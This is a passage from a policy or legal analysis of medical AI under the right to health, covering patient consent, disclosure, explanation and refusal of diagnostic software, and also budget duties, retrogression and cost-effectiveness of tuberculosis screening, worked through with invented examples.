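A clinic can use an accurate tool in ways its patients would object to. A patient may want to know that software read her X-ray, to hear a reason for the result, or to have a person look at the image. She may also not want the company that sold the software to keep a copy of the image.

These concerns come under acceptability, in paragraph 12(c) of General Comment 14, and under the freedom from treatment or experimentation without consent, in paragraph 8. Both passages are non-binding interpretation by the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, and Article 12 itself does not mention consent, confidentiality or culture. But many states have also joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, whose binding text prohibits medical experiments on people without their free consent (Article 7)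 and protects privacy (Article 17).

Software that reads an X-ray does not obviously count as treatment. The man with the cough agreed to the X-ray, and the program only analyses the resulting image. The case for requiring consent is much clearer when a system adjusts a patient's insulin dose by itself, because it acts on the body.

Using an unproven diagnostic tool is better classed as experimentation. A ministry that draws lots to decide which clinics get the software first is doing research on patients. General Comment 25 includes participants' free and informed consent among the ethical standards for research. The ministry should therefore ask patients for consent before they take part, and leave any exception to an ethics committee.

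### Telling the patient

Doctors already use many aids that affect treatment but that they rarely mention to patients. Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, give the examples of automatic readers of heart tracings and rule-based risk scores. American consent law requires doctors to disclose whatever would be material to a reasonable patient's decision to accept a service. Law professor Sara Gerke, interviewed in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), thinks that in most cases this does not necessarily oblige a doctor to mention AI, though there is little case law. Van Kolfschooten (2024), in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, finds the position in Europe no clearer and points out that patients cannot refuse software they do not know about.

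The right to health gives disclosure moderate support. In General Comment 14, the Committee asks states to support people in making informed choices about their health, and treats deliberately withholding or misrepresenting information "vital to health protection or treatment" as a violation. Letting the man with the cough believe that a radiologist cleared his X-ray when only software did is misrepresentation, and could stop him from coming back if the cough persists. If a radiologist read the image and software merely checked it, the clinic's silence is much harder to call a breach. A reasonable rule would therefore make disclosure depend on how much the software decides. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2025) similarly favours disclosing higher-risk systems and spending no time on low-impact ones.

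Patients disagree about whether they want to be told when AI is used in their diagnosis. In interviews and focus groups reported in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient compared his doctor to a plumber, whose tools he never asks about, while another wanted to be told so that he would know AI had influenced his doctor's opinion. Focus group participants in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* mostly wanted to be told beforehand, and thought consent especially important when the stakes were high. Of 18 radiologists interviewed for *From resistance to reliance*, 10 said patients should be informed and able to consent, while 5 saw no need if a radiologist reviewed the result, because patients aren't told about other image processing either.

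In *Attitudes of people living with dementia and their carers*, several British participants felt no need to be told because they were confident that the National Health Service would have tested any tool it approved. A ministry that has not tested its software would be taking advantage of that confidence.

Disclosure may also put people off. Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, showed 1,762 Americans the same description of a doctor, varying only what it said about AI. They measured willingness to seek the doctor's help on a scale from 0 to 1:

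| What the description said about AI | Average willingness to seek help |
|---|---|
| The doctor does not use it | 0.63 |
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| The doctor uses it moderately | 0.34 |
| The doctor uses it extensively | 0.30 |

The drop from 0.50 to 0.34 roughly measures how much a doctor who uses AI loses by mentioning it. The effect is large and held across age, gender, education and party. But the description used ChatGPT as its example and did not suggest that AI might make the doctor more accurate. The experiment dates from June 2024, and frequent AI users were less put off, so the effect may have shrunk since.

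How a doctor uses the software can also affect patients' trust. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked members of the German public to imagine visits to an eye doctor. On a scale of 1 to 7, average trust in the doctor's decision was 5.37 when the software only highlighted features of the eye images, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. Willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly. A second experiment with 570 people found the same gap in trust when the doctor looked at the images and the software's suggestion together, but not when the doctor judged the images first.

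Hospitals with enough doctors can adopt that order of work, which may also make doctors less likely to defer to the software. The rural clinic has nobody to judge the X-ray first, and neither experiment tested a nurse working alone with software. If disclosure keeps some people with tuberculosis away, the ministry has a public health reason not to tell patients about the software. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* also reports a warning from Mello and colleagues that disclosing every tool can overwhelm patients and erode trust. But a programme that depends on patients not finding out is fragile. It would be better for the nurse to tell them that a computer checks the X-ray, that the ministry has tested the software on local patients, and that a laboratory test will confirm any suspicion.

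### Explaining the result

In General Comment 25, the Committee asks that the risks of medical treatments be evaluated and communicated clearly enough for patients to give informed consent. It also asks that the decisions of autonomous systems be explainable, but does not specify who should receive an explanation or how detailed it should be. An engineer looking for a fault, a doctor deciding whether to trust a tool's flag and a patient deciding whether to take a sputum test need different explanations.

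For images, a common method of explanation is the saliency map, which colours the parts of the picture that most influenced the score. A map might highlight the upper left lung, but it would not show whether the program had responded to active tuberculosis, an old scar or a mark on the film. Van Kolfschooten notes that such maps do not necessarily provide what people need to understand a result. She cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians struggled to recognise systematically biased programs even when given image-based explanations. Language models can write fluent reasons for a diagnosis, which are easier to read, but those reasons may not match the process that produced the answer.

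Doctors can usually explain a diagnosis better than an AI system can, according to Ploug and Holm (2023) in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*. A doctor looks for the condition that best accounts for the symptoms and can go through that reasoning with the patient. Even "I have seen many patients with symptoms like yours" gives the patient some reason for the diagnosis. The doctor also adapts the explanation to the patient's understanding and worries, which Ploug and Holm regard as a moral task as much as a technical one.

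If patients had a strict right to an explanation of that kind, hospitals could not use any program whose results a doctor could not reconstruct. Ploug and Holm reject such a right. They argue that patients expect the best available care, so if a program is clearly more accurate than doctors, patients should have a right to be offered its diagnosis even though nobody can explain it. The Thai eye-screening software found more sight-threatening disease than the retina specialists, so this situation is realistic. Suppose an unexplainable program finds 90 of every 100 people with a disease and an explainable one finds 80. Insisting on the explainable one would leave ten more people undiagnosed, which is hard to reconcile with a right to health.

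Ploug and Holm would replace a doctor's explanation with four kinds of information for patients: how the system uses data, what biases it may have, how well it performs, and how the work is divided between the system and the staff. A ministry that has tested its X-ray software locally could fit most of this on one sheet of paper. The man with the cough needs to know that the software misses about two in ten people with tuberculosis, so he should return if he is still coughing in two weeks. *Between AI law and patient reality* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) reports a recommendation for standards that measure whether patients can use the information they get. A clinic could start by asking patients on their way out what their result means and what they should do next.

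Privacy law offers a more definite claim, but to fewer people. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to a fully automated decision must receive meaningful information about the logic involved. Scholars dispute whether this gives them a right to have an individual decision explained. The EU AI Act creates such a right but, as van Kolfschooten points out, excludes medical devices from it.

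### Refusing the software

In *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare*, a 2025 Royal Society of Medicine commentary, Thomas Ploug and four colleagues argue that regulating products by their level of risk is not enough, because patients differ in how much accuracy, bias and human involvement matter to them. They call for rights to request an explanation, to give or withdraw consent, to seek a second opinion, and to refuse diagnosis or screening based on publicly available data. The last right would cover, for example, a program that looked for signs of depression in people's social media posts. The case for requiring consent is strong there, because these people would never have gone to a clinic or asked for a diagnosis.

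The right to refuse software in ordinary care is harder to define. In General Comment 25, the Committee holds that states must guarantee everyone the right "to choose or refuse the treatment they want" with full knowledge of the risks and benefits. That lets a patient decline an X-ray, but it does not clearly let her have the X-ray and insist that a person read it. Van Kolfschooten reaches a similar conclusion about European health law, where the right to physical integrity allows patients to refuse an automated procedure but does not guarantee them one without AI. A patient who refuses the software at the rural clinic faces a two-week wait, and *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* observes that a right of refusal does little good when there is no alternative.

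A right to refuse is also hard to apply in practice when the software is part of the machine, as some is. A patient can hardly refuse the program that sharpens an X-ray image or prints a reading beside a heart tracing unless the hospital keeps older equipment. The right makes sense only for steps that staff can leave out.

Where staff can leave the software out, the effect on other patients depends on how many people refuse it. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, the software cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. If one woman in ten chose two human readers instead, the saving would fall to about 40 per cent. A hospital could probably manage with that, but if half the women refused, the saving would be only 22 per cent and waiting times might get longer. The trial's evidence also suggests that women who refused would be less likely to have a cancer found at that screening.

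Article 22 of the GDPR comes closest to a legal right of refusal. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the lender almost always refuses a loan when the score is low. The ruling casts doubt on the usual assumption that Article 22 does not apply when a clinician makes the final decision. European data protection authorities also require human involvement to be meaningful, meaning the person must be competent to change the decision.

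Van Kolfschooten concludes that how Article 22 of the GDPR applies to medicine remains uncertain and would depend on the case. On her analysis, a radiologist who reads the image and considers the software's suggestion probably takes the decision outside Article 22. A nurse who cannot read X-rays and sends home everyone the software clears probably does not. Patients with the least access to doctors would therefore have the strongest claim to human intervention if they lived in the EU. However, an EU state can pass a law authorising the automated decision, provided the law includes suitable safeguards.

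Tuberculosis raises the question of whether a state may screen people against their will. In General Comment 14, the Committee accepts coercive treatment only in exceptional cases, including to control communicable diseases, and requires any restriction to be the least restrictive available, limited in time and open to review. Being flagged by the software could not justify detaining anyone, because most people flagged in screening do not have tuberculosis and a sputum test would identify those who do.

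### A second opinion

Ploug and Holm prefer a right to a second opinion over a right to refuse. A patient who refuses the software avoids its mistakes but also loses its benefits, and fewer people will want to refuse as programs improve. Consent can also become a habit, given just to get on with the appointment. A second opinion lets the patient keep the benefits and correct the mistakes. They think patients particularly need one with AI because doctors can defer to software, and because a fixed program, unlike a doctor, cannot reconsider the same image, so its answer needs an independent check.

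In their view, another program could do that check instead of a human, provided it were independent. This would be cheap at the 80 cents per reading paid in South Africa and Lesotho. Independence is hard to establish, however, because two companies may have trained their programs on the same public images, so the programs could make the same mistakes.

For tuberculosis, a sputum test is a better second opinion than another reading of the X-ray. Patients whom the software flags get this test anyway, so a right to a second opinion matters mainly to those it clears. In the earlier example of 100 coughing patients, with the threshold at 0.6, the software flags 17 and clears 83, two of whom have tuberculosis. If one in ten of the cleared patients asks for a test, the laboratory has about eight more to run. If it can run only 20 tests and draws lots among all 25 patients, it will find six or seven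 cases on average. Without the extra requests, it would have found all eight cases among the flagged patients. A badly designed right to a second opinion can therefore leave other patients undiagnosed.

The laboratory could avoid this by testing flagged patients first and using the three remaining places for people who ask. Among those who ask, it could also give priority to people still coughing after two weeks, who are more likely to be ill.

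General Comment 14 does not mention second opinions. The best argument for them from the right to health is that appropriate care includes some way of catching errors. This would more readily justify letting patients return to the clinic than giving a specialist to everyone who asks. The GDPR is more specific, giving patients the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome when a fully automated decision rests on consent or a contract.

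### Using records to train software

Existing hospital records are the easiest source of training cases, but patients gave that information to get care. General Comment 14 protects the confidentiality of personal health data under both acceptability and access to information. General Comment 25 calls it crucial to regulate the ownership and control of data according to human rights principles. Neither settles whether a hospital may use old X-rays to train a program without asking the patients.

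Van Kolfschooten explains that consent means different things in health law and data protection law. In health law, consent to an operation protects the patient's control over her body, and the doctor must discuss the alternatives. The GDPR does not always require consent to use health data, since it also allows other legal grounds, such as public interest and scientific research. Van Kolfschooten also doubts that data consent protects patients much in practice, since people who need care can seldom say no and few can absorb all the information.

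*Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models* lists separate consent for each use of a person's data, and the ability to withdraw at any time, among proposals put to an expert panel. Withdrawal works well if it happens before training. After training, deleting an X-ray from the collection does not remove its influence on the program, so the developer would have to retrain the program or accept that the withdrawal applies only to future versions.

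Asking each patient for consent can also worsen inequality. If people in group B, the minority for whom the software is less accurate, have learned to distrust the authorities and refuse more often, the next version will be trained on even fewer of their images. A ministry might reasonably tell all patients about this use of their images, let them opt out, and focus on earning group B's trust.

Whether it is acceptable to reuse patients' records depends largely on who uses them and for what. A ministry that tests software on stored X-rays under its own control does so to protect the patients who will depend on the tool. A company that keeps the images to build its next product has a commercial purpose that patients did not have in mind when they came for care. Van Kolfschooten warns that such uses strain the rule against using data for purposes incompatible with the one it was collected for.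 The ministry can settle this in the contract by barring the seller from keeping images or training on them unless patients have agreed. Confidentiality also affects access, as Mofokeng's example of HIV patients and the biometric identity system shows.

### Language, culture and indigenous peoples

The ministry's information sheet is useless to patients who cannot read it. In General Comment 25, the Committee asks states to explain science and share its applications in ways that help people in different cultures accept them, without compromising quality, and to adapt them for people with disabilities. An X-ray program produces a number, which a nurse who speaks the patient's language can explain. A language model that questions patients directly has to interpret their descriptions of symptoms correctly, so the ministry should test it in each language patients will use.

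People may also find software unacceptable because it seems impersonal. Participants in the German experiments felt more strongly that the doctor had overlooked their individual circumstances when the software suggested a diagnosis. The largest recent survey, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), covered 13,806 patients in 43 countries. They generally supported AI but preferred explainable systems and decisions led by doctors. Because this was a convenience sample of people who had already reached a hospital, their preferences may differ from those of people without access to a doctor.

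*The Duty to Care*, a forthcoming article co-written by Tamar Tavory of Bar-Ilan University, makes a broader criticism of these rights. It argues that rules about notice, privacy and human oversight assume an independent person weighing options, but patients are often frightened, confused or dependent on whoever is treating them. The criticism is persuasive in the case of a rural clinic, where a nurse who sits with a patient and explains a worrying result may help him more than a consent form would.

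Indigenous peoples have a further claim, held by the community as well as by each patient. In General Comment 14, the Committee says that they have a right to specific measures to improve their access to health services, and that states should provide resources for them to "design, deliver and control such services". In General Comment 25, it says that research, decisions and policies relating to science that affect them require genuine consultation aimed at obtaining their free, prior and informed consent. Both are interpretations of the Covenant, which does not mention indigenous peoples.

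For the X-ray software, control would mean that a community's own health authority helps decide whether to use the tool, where to set the threshold, who explains the results and who holds the images. The community has a collective interest in the images because, even without patients' names, a collection labelled by village can reveal that one village has a high rate of tuberculosis, and outsiders may then treat everyone from there differently. Individual consent forms do not address that risk, since each patient can agree only to the use of their own X-ray.

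Collective control can conflict with an individual's wishes. If a community's leaders reject the software, a member with a cough may still want it to read his X-ray that day. The Committee recognises in General Comment 25 that people can come under social pressure to accept traditional treatment instead of the best available medical care, and requires states to guarantee their choice. The ministry could respect both the leaders' decision and the member's choice by keeping the software out of the community's clinic and paying for any member who wants the examination to have it elsewhere.

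## Progressive realisation, limited budgets and the minimum every state owes

Testing software on local patients, running extra sputum tests and keeping a person available for patients who refuse the software all cost money. A ministry with a small budget cannot do everything at once, and the Covenant does not require it to. Article 2(1) governs how quickly it must act and how much of its money it must use.

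### Article 2(1), clause by clause

Article 2(1) is binding but only one sentence long. The main guide to it is the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 3* (1990), which, like all general comments, is not binding.

Each state undertakes "to take steps". The Committee notes that in the French text the state promises to act and in the Spanish to adopt measures, and it holds that nothing in the treaty qualifies this promise. However poor a state is, it must start within a reasonably short time of joining, and its steps must be deliberate, concrete and aimed at the goal. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (2007) later added, in *An Evaluation of the Obligation to Take Steps*, that a shortage of resources alone cannot justify inaction. Of the ministry's options for its rural X-rays, waiting for better evidence is the most likely to fail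 this test, and it probably does fail if the ministry is only waiting for somebody else to publish a study. Trying the software in ten clinics and setting a date for a decision would be a step.

The state must act "to the maximum of its available resources". According to General Comment 3, the drafters meant both the state's own resources and those available from other countries. A ministry that turns down donated software may therefore have to give a reason, though it will often have a good one, such as a licence that is free only for the first year. Available resources also include money a state could reasonably raise. A report published by the UN Economic and Social Council (2017) treats expanding revenue as part of the duty. In *Tax policy and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (2025), the Committee criticises states that keep income taxes low without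 adequately addressing high inequality. A health minister may not control taxes, but the state is the party to the treaty, so an empty health budget does not fully excuse it.

The Covenant requires states to work towards "achieving progressively" the full realisation of its rights. The Committee calls this a necessary flexibility, but reads it as a duty to move "as expeditiously and effectively as possible". Speed and effectiveness can conflict. Software can be running in a clinic within months, while a radiologist takes years to train, but a fast rollout is not effective if it sends patients to a laboratory with no spare capacity.

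Finally, the state must use "all appropriate means", including legislation. It chooses the means, but the Committee wants the state's reports to explain why it considers them the most appropriate, and the Committee makes the final judgement. The ministry should therefore record why it chose software over laboratory tests, or the reverse, when it decides.

### Unable or unwilling

In General Comment 14, the Committee distinguishes a state that is unable to meet its obligations from one that is unwilling. A state that is unwilling to use the maximum of its resources violates Article 12. A state that says it lacks resources must give priority to its obligations under the right. It must also prove that it has made every effort to use what it has, which matters because patients cannot audit a national budget themselves.

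Suppose two ministries each leave 200 rural clinics unable to diagnose tuberculosis. The first has spent its money on sputum tests at the busiest clinics, asked donors for help with the others and published a timetable. The second has spent the same amount on a scanner for a capital-city hospital whose fees few people can afford. Patients at the 200 clinics are equally badly off in both cases, but only the second ministry is clearly in breach. The Committee's examples of violations include misallocating public money so that vulnerable people go without.

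When a state blames a lack of resources for a backward step, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights looks at the country's level of development, the severity of the alleged breach, any recession, and competing claims such as a natural disaster or war. It also asks whether the state looked for low-cost options and sought international help. Software at 80 cents a reading is a low-cost option, so a ministry that says it cannot afford to have X-rays read should at least have considered it. This argument is limited because the whole screening visit, not just the reading, cost about $20 in South Africa and Lesotho.

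### The minimum core

The risk of progressive realisation is that a government can always say it will fulfil the right eventually. Forman, Caraoshi and colleagues (2016), in *Conceptualising minimum core obligations under the right to health*, explain that human rights bodies developed the idea of an inviolable core to stop this from making the duty meaningless. Paragraph 43 of the Committee's General Comment 14 lists six core obligations for health, and paragraph 44 adds five "of comparable priority", but neither list mentions software.

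| Paragraph | What the state must do | Where a diagnostic tool comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 43(a) | Ensure access to health facilities, goods and services without discrimination, especially for vulnerable groups | Which clinics and patients get the tool |
| 43(b) | Ensure access to adequate, safe food and freedom from hunger | Only as a competing claim on the budget |
| 43(c) | Ensure access to basic shelter, housing, sanitation and safe water | Only as a competing claim on the budget |
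| 43(d) | Provide essential drugs, as WHO defines them | Treatment for the patients whom the tool helps to find |
| 43(e) | Distribute all health facilities, goods and services equitably | Whether remote districts get their share |
| 43(f) | Adopt and carry out a national health strategy, based on epidemiological evidence and open to participation | Whether the strategy covers the tool and measures its results |
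| 44(a) | Ensure reproductive, maternal and child health care | Software for reading pregnancy scans, for example |
| 44(b) | Provide immunisation against the major infectious diseases | Only as a competing claim on the budget |
| 44(c) | Take measures to prevent, treat and control epidemic and endemic diseases | Tuberculosis screening |
| 44(d) | Provide education and information about the main health problems | Telling patients what a result means |
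| 44(e) | Provide appropriate training for health personnel | Teaching nurses to use the tool and notice its mistakes |

Oddly, this division makes supplying tuberculosis medicines a core obligation, while finding the people who need them falls under disease control, which is only "of comparable priority".

The Committee has also given different answers on whether poverty can excuse a failure to meet the core. In 1990 it held that any assessment must take account of a country's resource constraints and that a state could defend itself by showing it had made "every effort" to meet the minimum. In 2000, in General Comment 14, it declared the core obligations for health non-derogable and wrote that a state could not justify failing to meet them "under any circumstances whatsoever". In 2007 it repeated the 1990 test. In 2020, in General Comment 25, it let a state show that it had made "every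 reasonable effort", taking into account all the Covenant rights and the resources available at home and from abroad.

A government's lawyer would rely on the 2020 wording, and a patient's lawyer on the stricter 2000 wording. The stricter rule may survive for health because General Comment 25 is about the right to benefit from science in Article 15. But the core obligations in General Comment 25 include ensuring access to applications of science that are "critical to the enjoyment of the right to health". A test for tuberculosis could therefore fall under both comments, and a state that failed to provide it could have a defence under the 2020 comment but not under the 2000 one.

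Calling the minimum duties "non-derogable" does not settle whether a lack of money can excuse a state from them. Derogation means formally suspending a right in an emergency, and Warwick points out in *Socio-economic rights during economic crises* that the Covenant has no clause permitting it. One sensible reading is that the duties that cost little, such as not discriminating and having a strategy, bind every state unconditionally, while a state that cannot pay for drugs or clean water must prove its efforts. The Committee has not adopted that reading, and the text of General Comment 14 is against it.

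### Is the core worth keeping?

Although written by supporters of the minimum core, *What could a strengthened right to health bring* finds that the Committee's definition places financially unrealistic demands on poor countries. It also finds that the Committee never explained which services count as essential primary care, how the two lists relate, or what rich countries must pay for. South Africa's Constitutional Court has refused to adopt the core, citing limited resources and the Committee's lack of specificity, and instead asks whether the government has acted reasonably. In 2009 it rejected a claim by five Soweto residents that Johannesburg's free water allowance was too small.

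Another worry is that governments will treat the minimum as all they owe. Fukuda-Parr (2018) objects that the core has shrunk to a list of affordable goods and services. The People's Health Movement, an activist network, fears that the poor will get a basic package while the rich get full care. Diagnostic software could easily become part of the basic package for poor districts.

The philosopher John Tasioulas defends a narrower idea of the core. Melbourne Law School's *Minimum Core Obligations* summarises his view that core obligations are those every state must meet fully and immediately. Whether courts can enforce them, or whether a state may suspend them in an emergency, is a separate matter. The idea is useful because it helps a government decide what to do first. In an interview with EachOther, Tasioulas declined to list the core obligations because he lacked the knowledge to do so,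 but said that avoiding hunger is a more realistic immediate duty than something that demands far more resources.

His test is useful for diagnostic tools. Many clinics have no X-ray machine, so not every state could immediately put X-ray software in every clinic, and providing it cannot be a core obligation in his sense. But every state could avoid placing the software only where influential people live. The defenders' reply is less convincing for expensive health services, because without a list, a poor ministry still doesn't know whether tuberculosis screening comes before maternity care.

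National benefit packages may help more. Chile's plan lists 80 conditions it covers, so patients have something definite to claim. A package could include tuberculosis diagnosis without specifying whether a person, software or a laboratory should make it, so the method could change as tools improve. But packages still need funding, and Uganda has consistently failed to deliver its minimum packages.

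### Backward steps

The Committee derived the rule against backward steps from the duty to move forward, in one sentence of General Comment 3. Article 2(1) does not mention such steps. Under General Comment 14, a state that takes a backward step, or "retrogressive measure", must prove that it first considered all the alternatives with great care, and that the measure is justified in light of the Covenant rights as a whole and the full use of its available resources.

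The rule against retrogression is weaker in practice than its wording suggests. Warwick's *Unwinding retrogression* (2019) counts nine different versions of the rule in the Committee's work, and only nine mentions in its conclusions on individual states in the five years after the 2007–8 financial crisis. Warwick also separates backward measures, such as a repealed law or a drastic budget cut, from backward effects, which someone has to demonstrate with evidence gathered over time. If a health ministry dismisses its radiologists, the measure is visible immediately. If it buys diagnostic software and then fails to replace radiologists as they retire, there may be no single decision to challenge, and patients would have to show that diagnosis had got worse.

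Warwick also finds the word "deliberate" ambiguous. It may mean that the state chose the measure, or that it chose to make people worse off. Most scholars he cites take the second view, which would excuse nearly every government that replaces staff with software, since each will say it expected better care. The first view protects patients better. It also fits the Committee's demand for careful consideration, which would make little sense if a measure were deliberate only when the state meant to do harm.

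The Committee's test for cuts developed during the austerity that followed the crisis. In a 2012 letter to states, its chairperson accepted that some adjustments are inevitable, but required them to be temporary, necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory. Warwick criticises the letter for treating a crisis as a special case in which states may depart from their ordinary duties. In *Public debt, austerity measures and the International Covenant* (2016), the full Committee kept most of the conditions. A backward step is necessary only if any other policy, or doing nothing, would be worse for Covenant rights. It must last no longer than needed and leave the minimum core intact. For social security, the Committee also asks whether the state examined alternatives, whether the people affected took part, and whether there was an independent review. These questions are easy to apply to health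 as well. Also in 2016, the Committee recommended that the United Kingdom review its austerity policies since 2010 and assess their effects, particularly on women, children and disabled people, according to the Equality and Human Rights Commission's *ICESCR concluding observations 2016, paragraph 19*.

In an invented example, a ministry replaces the radiologists in its district hospitals with software trained only to detect tuberculosis. The radiologists read 40,000 chest X-rays a year, of which 400 show tuberculosis and 800 show something else serious, such as pneumonia or a tumour. They find three quarters of each group, which is 300 tuberculosis patients and 600 others. The software finds 90 per cent of the tuberculosis patients, or 360, but none of the others. The seller can truthfully say that the software finds more tuberculosis than the radiologists did, but the number of people diagnosed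 falls from 900 to 360 a year.

Replacing the radiologists with software is a backward step, and the ministry would struggle to justify it. It could instead keep them and use the software to put suspicious images at the top of the pile. If it cannot pay them all, it could keep half of them and send images between hospitals. The replacement would also be hard to undo, because new radiologists take years to train, while the Committee wants backward steps to last only as long as they are needed. The right protects patients' access to good care, not a particular job, so there might be no backward step if the software found all the conditions at least as well in a local test and somebody still did the radiologists' other work, such as ultrasound.

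The second policy involves a symptom checker, an app that asks people about their symptoms, suggests possible causes and advises whether to seek care. A year after launching it, a ministry sees that visits to rural clinics have fallen by a fifth, and closes 30 clinics. People with minor complaints may now be staying at home, or the app may have wrongly reassured people who were ill. The ministry cannot tell which from attendance figures.

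Even a perfect app cannot vaccinate a child, take a blood sample or hand over medicine, and its advice to see a nurse is less useful when the nearest nurse is 40 kilometres away. If the closed clinics served 150,000 people, 40 per cent of whom had no smartphone, 60,000 people lost a clinic and got nothing in return. They would probably be poorer and older than the rest. Non-discriminatory access is the first of the core obligations, and the Committee treats any backward step that is incompatible with those obligations as a violation. On that view, the ministry cannot justify the closures, however much money it saved.

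However, closing a clinic is not always unlawful. If a town has two half-empty clinics, the ministry could merge them and spend the savings on a vehicle that visits the villages. That would probably improve access, with or without an app.

### One million dollars, spent three ways

Most budget decisions are about where to spend new money. Suppose a health ministry has $1 million for tuberculosis screening. It could run X-ray screening with software in the towns, where 1 per cent of the people screened have tuberculosis, or send mobile teams without software to remote districts, where 3 per cent do. The figures are invented, and the cost per person covers everything up to a confirmed diagnosis.

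| Use of $1 million | Cost per person | People screened | With tuberculosis | Sensitivity | Cases found | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software in towns | $20 | 50,000 | 500 | 90% | 450 | $2,222 |
| Mobile teams without software, remote districts | $50 | 20,000 | 600 | 85% | 510 | $1,961 |
| Mobile teams with software, remote districts | $30 | 33,333 | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | $1,111 |

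In paragraph 19 of General Comment 14, the Committee warns that poor allocation of health resources can cause hidden discrimination. It says that investment should not disproportionately favour expensive curative services that often reach only "a small, privileged fraction of the population" over primary and preventive care, which benefits far more people.

Between screening in the towns and sending out mobile teams without AI, the right to health favours the mobile teams. The paragraph aims to keep money from going to people who are already well served, and townspeople can usually reach a hospital, while people in the remote districts often cannot. The mobile teams also find 60 more cases, although they cost more per person and miss a larger share of the disease. The town option screens two and a half times as many people, but the last part of the paragraph does not make that decisive, because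 all three options are preventive and none is a luxury for the few.

The Committee's rule concerns who benefits and at what cost, so it can count for or against the same program depending on where the ministry sends it. In the third row, software in the remote districts finds 900 cases, twice as many as in the towns. Spending the $1 million instead on software for a private hospital that few people could afford would clearly conflict with paragraph 19. In General Comment 25, the Committee asks states to prioritise innovations that especially serve people living in poverty, which also supports the choice in the third row.

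The advantage of the third option is fairly robust. It would still find as many cases as the teams without software if sensitivity fell to 51 per cent, or if the cost rose to about $53 a person. But screening the towns would cure more people if the share of diagnosed patients who complete treatment were less than half as high in remote areas as in the towns. The advantage also depends on the teams being able to reach 33,333 people. If only 20,000 live within reach, screening them with software would cost $600,000 and find 540 cases. The remaining $400,000 would pay to screen 20,000 townspeople, which would find another 180.

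### Health technology assessment

Many countries use health technology assessment to decide whether to pay for a medicine, a device or a programme. Analysts establish what care patients would get without it. They then gather evidence on how much the new option improves health, add up the costs, and calculate the extra cost of each extra unit of health. Many analysts use years of healthy life as the unit, so that a government can compare tuberculosis diagnostic software with, say, a vaccine. A good assessment also covers the total cost to the budget, who gains, and how much the result changes if an assumption is wrong.

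Sellers tend to leave out the comparison with existing care. Suppose remote clinics already use a symptom questionnaire that costs $10 a person and finds half of tuberculosis cases. Among 1,000 people, 30 of whom have the disease, it finds 15 cases for $10,000. X-rays with software find 27 for $30,000, or $1,111 per case. But the ministry would be paying an extra $20,000 to find 12 more cases, or $1,667 for each additional case. That may still be a good buy, but $1,667 is the figure to compare with other uses of the money.

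The screening campaign in South Africa and Lesotho studied by Harkare and colleagues (2026) cost about as much per person as the invented town programme. But each case cost $5,454 to find, compared with $2,222 in that more hopeful plan, chiefly because only about 0.4 per cent of the people screened had tuberculosis. The researchers calculated the cost per case found, which does not show how much the campaign improved health.

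Treatment rates from other programmes allow a rough estimate of how many patients the campaign would help. If 85.4 per cent of the 72 people diagnosed with tuberculosis started treatment, as in Mozambique, and treatment succeeded for 75 per cent of those, as in Pakistan, the campaign would lead to about 46 successful treatments, at roughly $8,500 each before the cost of medicines. If a third of these patients would have gone to a clinic anyway, the gain falls to about 31 successful treatments, at about $12,800 each. The campaign also diagnosed HIV and kept some people with tuberculosis from infecting others, so an assessment that ignored those benefits would undervalue it.

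The right to health gives a state good reasons to use this method but does not prescribe it. The core obligations in General Comment 25 include mechanisms to align government policy with the best available scientific evidence. The Committee's 2007 statement attaches great importance to transparent, participatory decisions. Publishing an assessment that rural patients and nurses had a chance to comment on would also give the ministry much of what it needs to prove that it used its resources well.

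A cost-effective choice can still conflict with the right to health, because the ordinary calculation gives every healthy year the same value, whoever gains it. An extended cost-effectiveness analysis, like the one of on-site sputum testing in Tanzania and Mozambique, also measures how health gains and household costs are distributed between richer and poorer groups. This is closer to the Committee's concerns about equity and affordability, though someone still has to decide how much a fairer distribution is worth.

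Suppose bad roads raise the cost of screening in the remote districts to $70 a person. The $1 million then screens 14,286 people there and finds about 386 cases, against 450 in the towns. The ministry could defend choosing the towns that year, since it would find 64 more people with a deadly disease and states have discretion over their priorities. But the roads will be just as bad next year, and if the ministry makes the same choice every year, people in the remote districts will never be screened. The ministry will then be failing in its core obligation to distribute health services equitably.

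## Whether the right can require a state to provide medical AI

Patients in remote districts might claim that the state owes them medical AI, not just a well-spent health budget. Neither the Covenant nor the Committee's general comments expressly grant this claim. The fullest argument that the right to health implies it comes from a June 2026 article by Prince and colleagues, five scholars at bioethics and law centres in Singapore, Oxford and Copenhagen. As scholarship, the article does not bind states.

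### The argument for a conditional duty

The argument begins with Article 12's promise of the "highest attainable standard" of health, which rises as medicine improves. Vaccines are the main example. Prince and colleagues ask when vaccines went from a recommended treatment to something people have a right to, and answer that vaccines prevent so much illness at such a reasonable cost that states owe them to people wherever they live.

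They describe two ways in which AI could raise the standard again. "Efficient AI" does existing work faster or more cheaply, such as reading scans or sorting patients in an emergency department. "Novel AI" makes possible care that no other means can provide, such as precision medicine, which tailors treatment to a patient's genes and other data too extensive for people to analyse unaided. They argue that a technology can become essential if it improves several of the Committee's four elements at once, and cite scholars who have made the same case for internet access.

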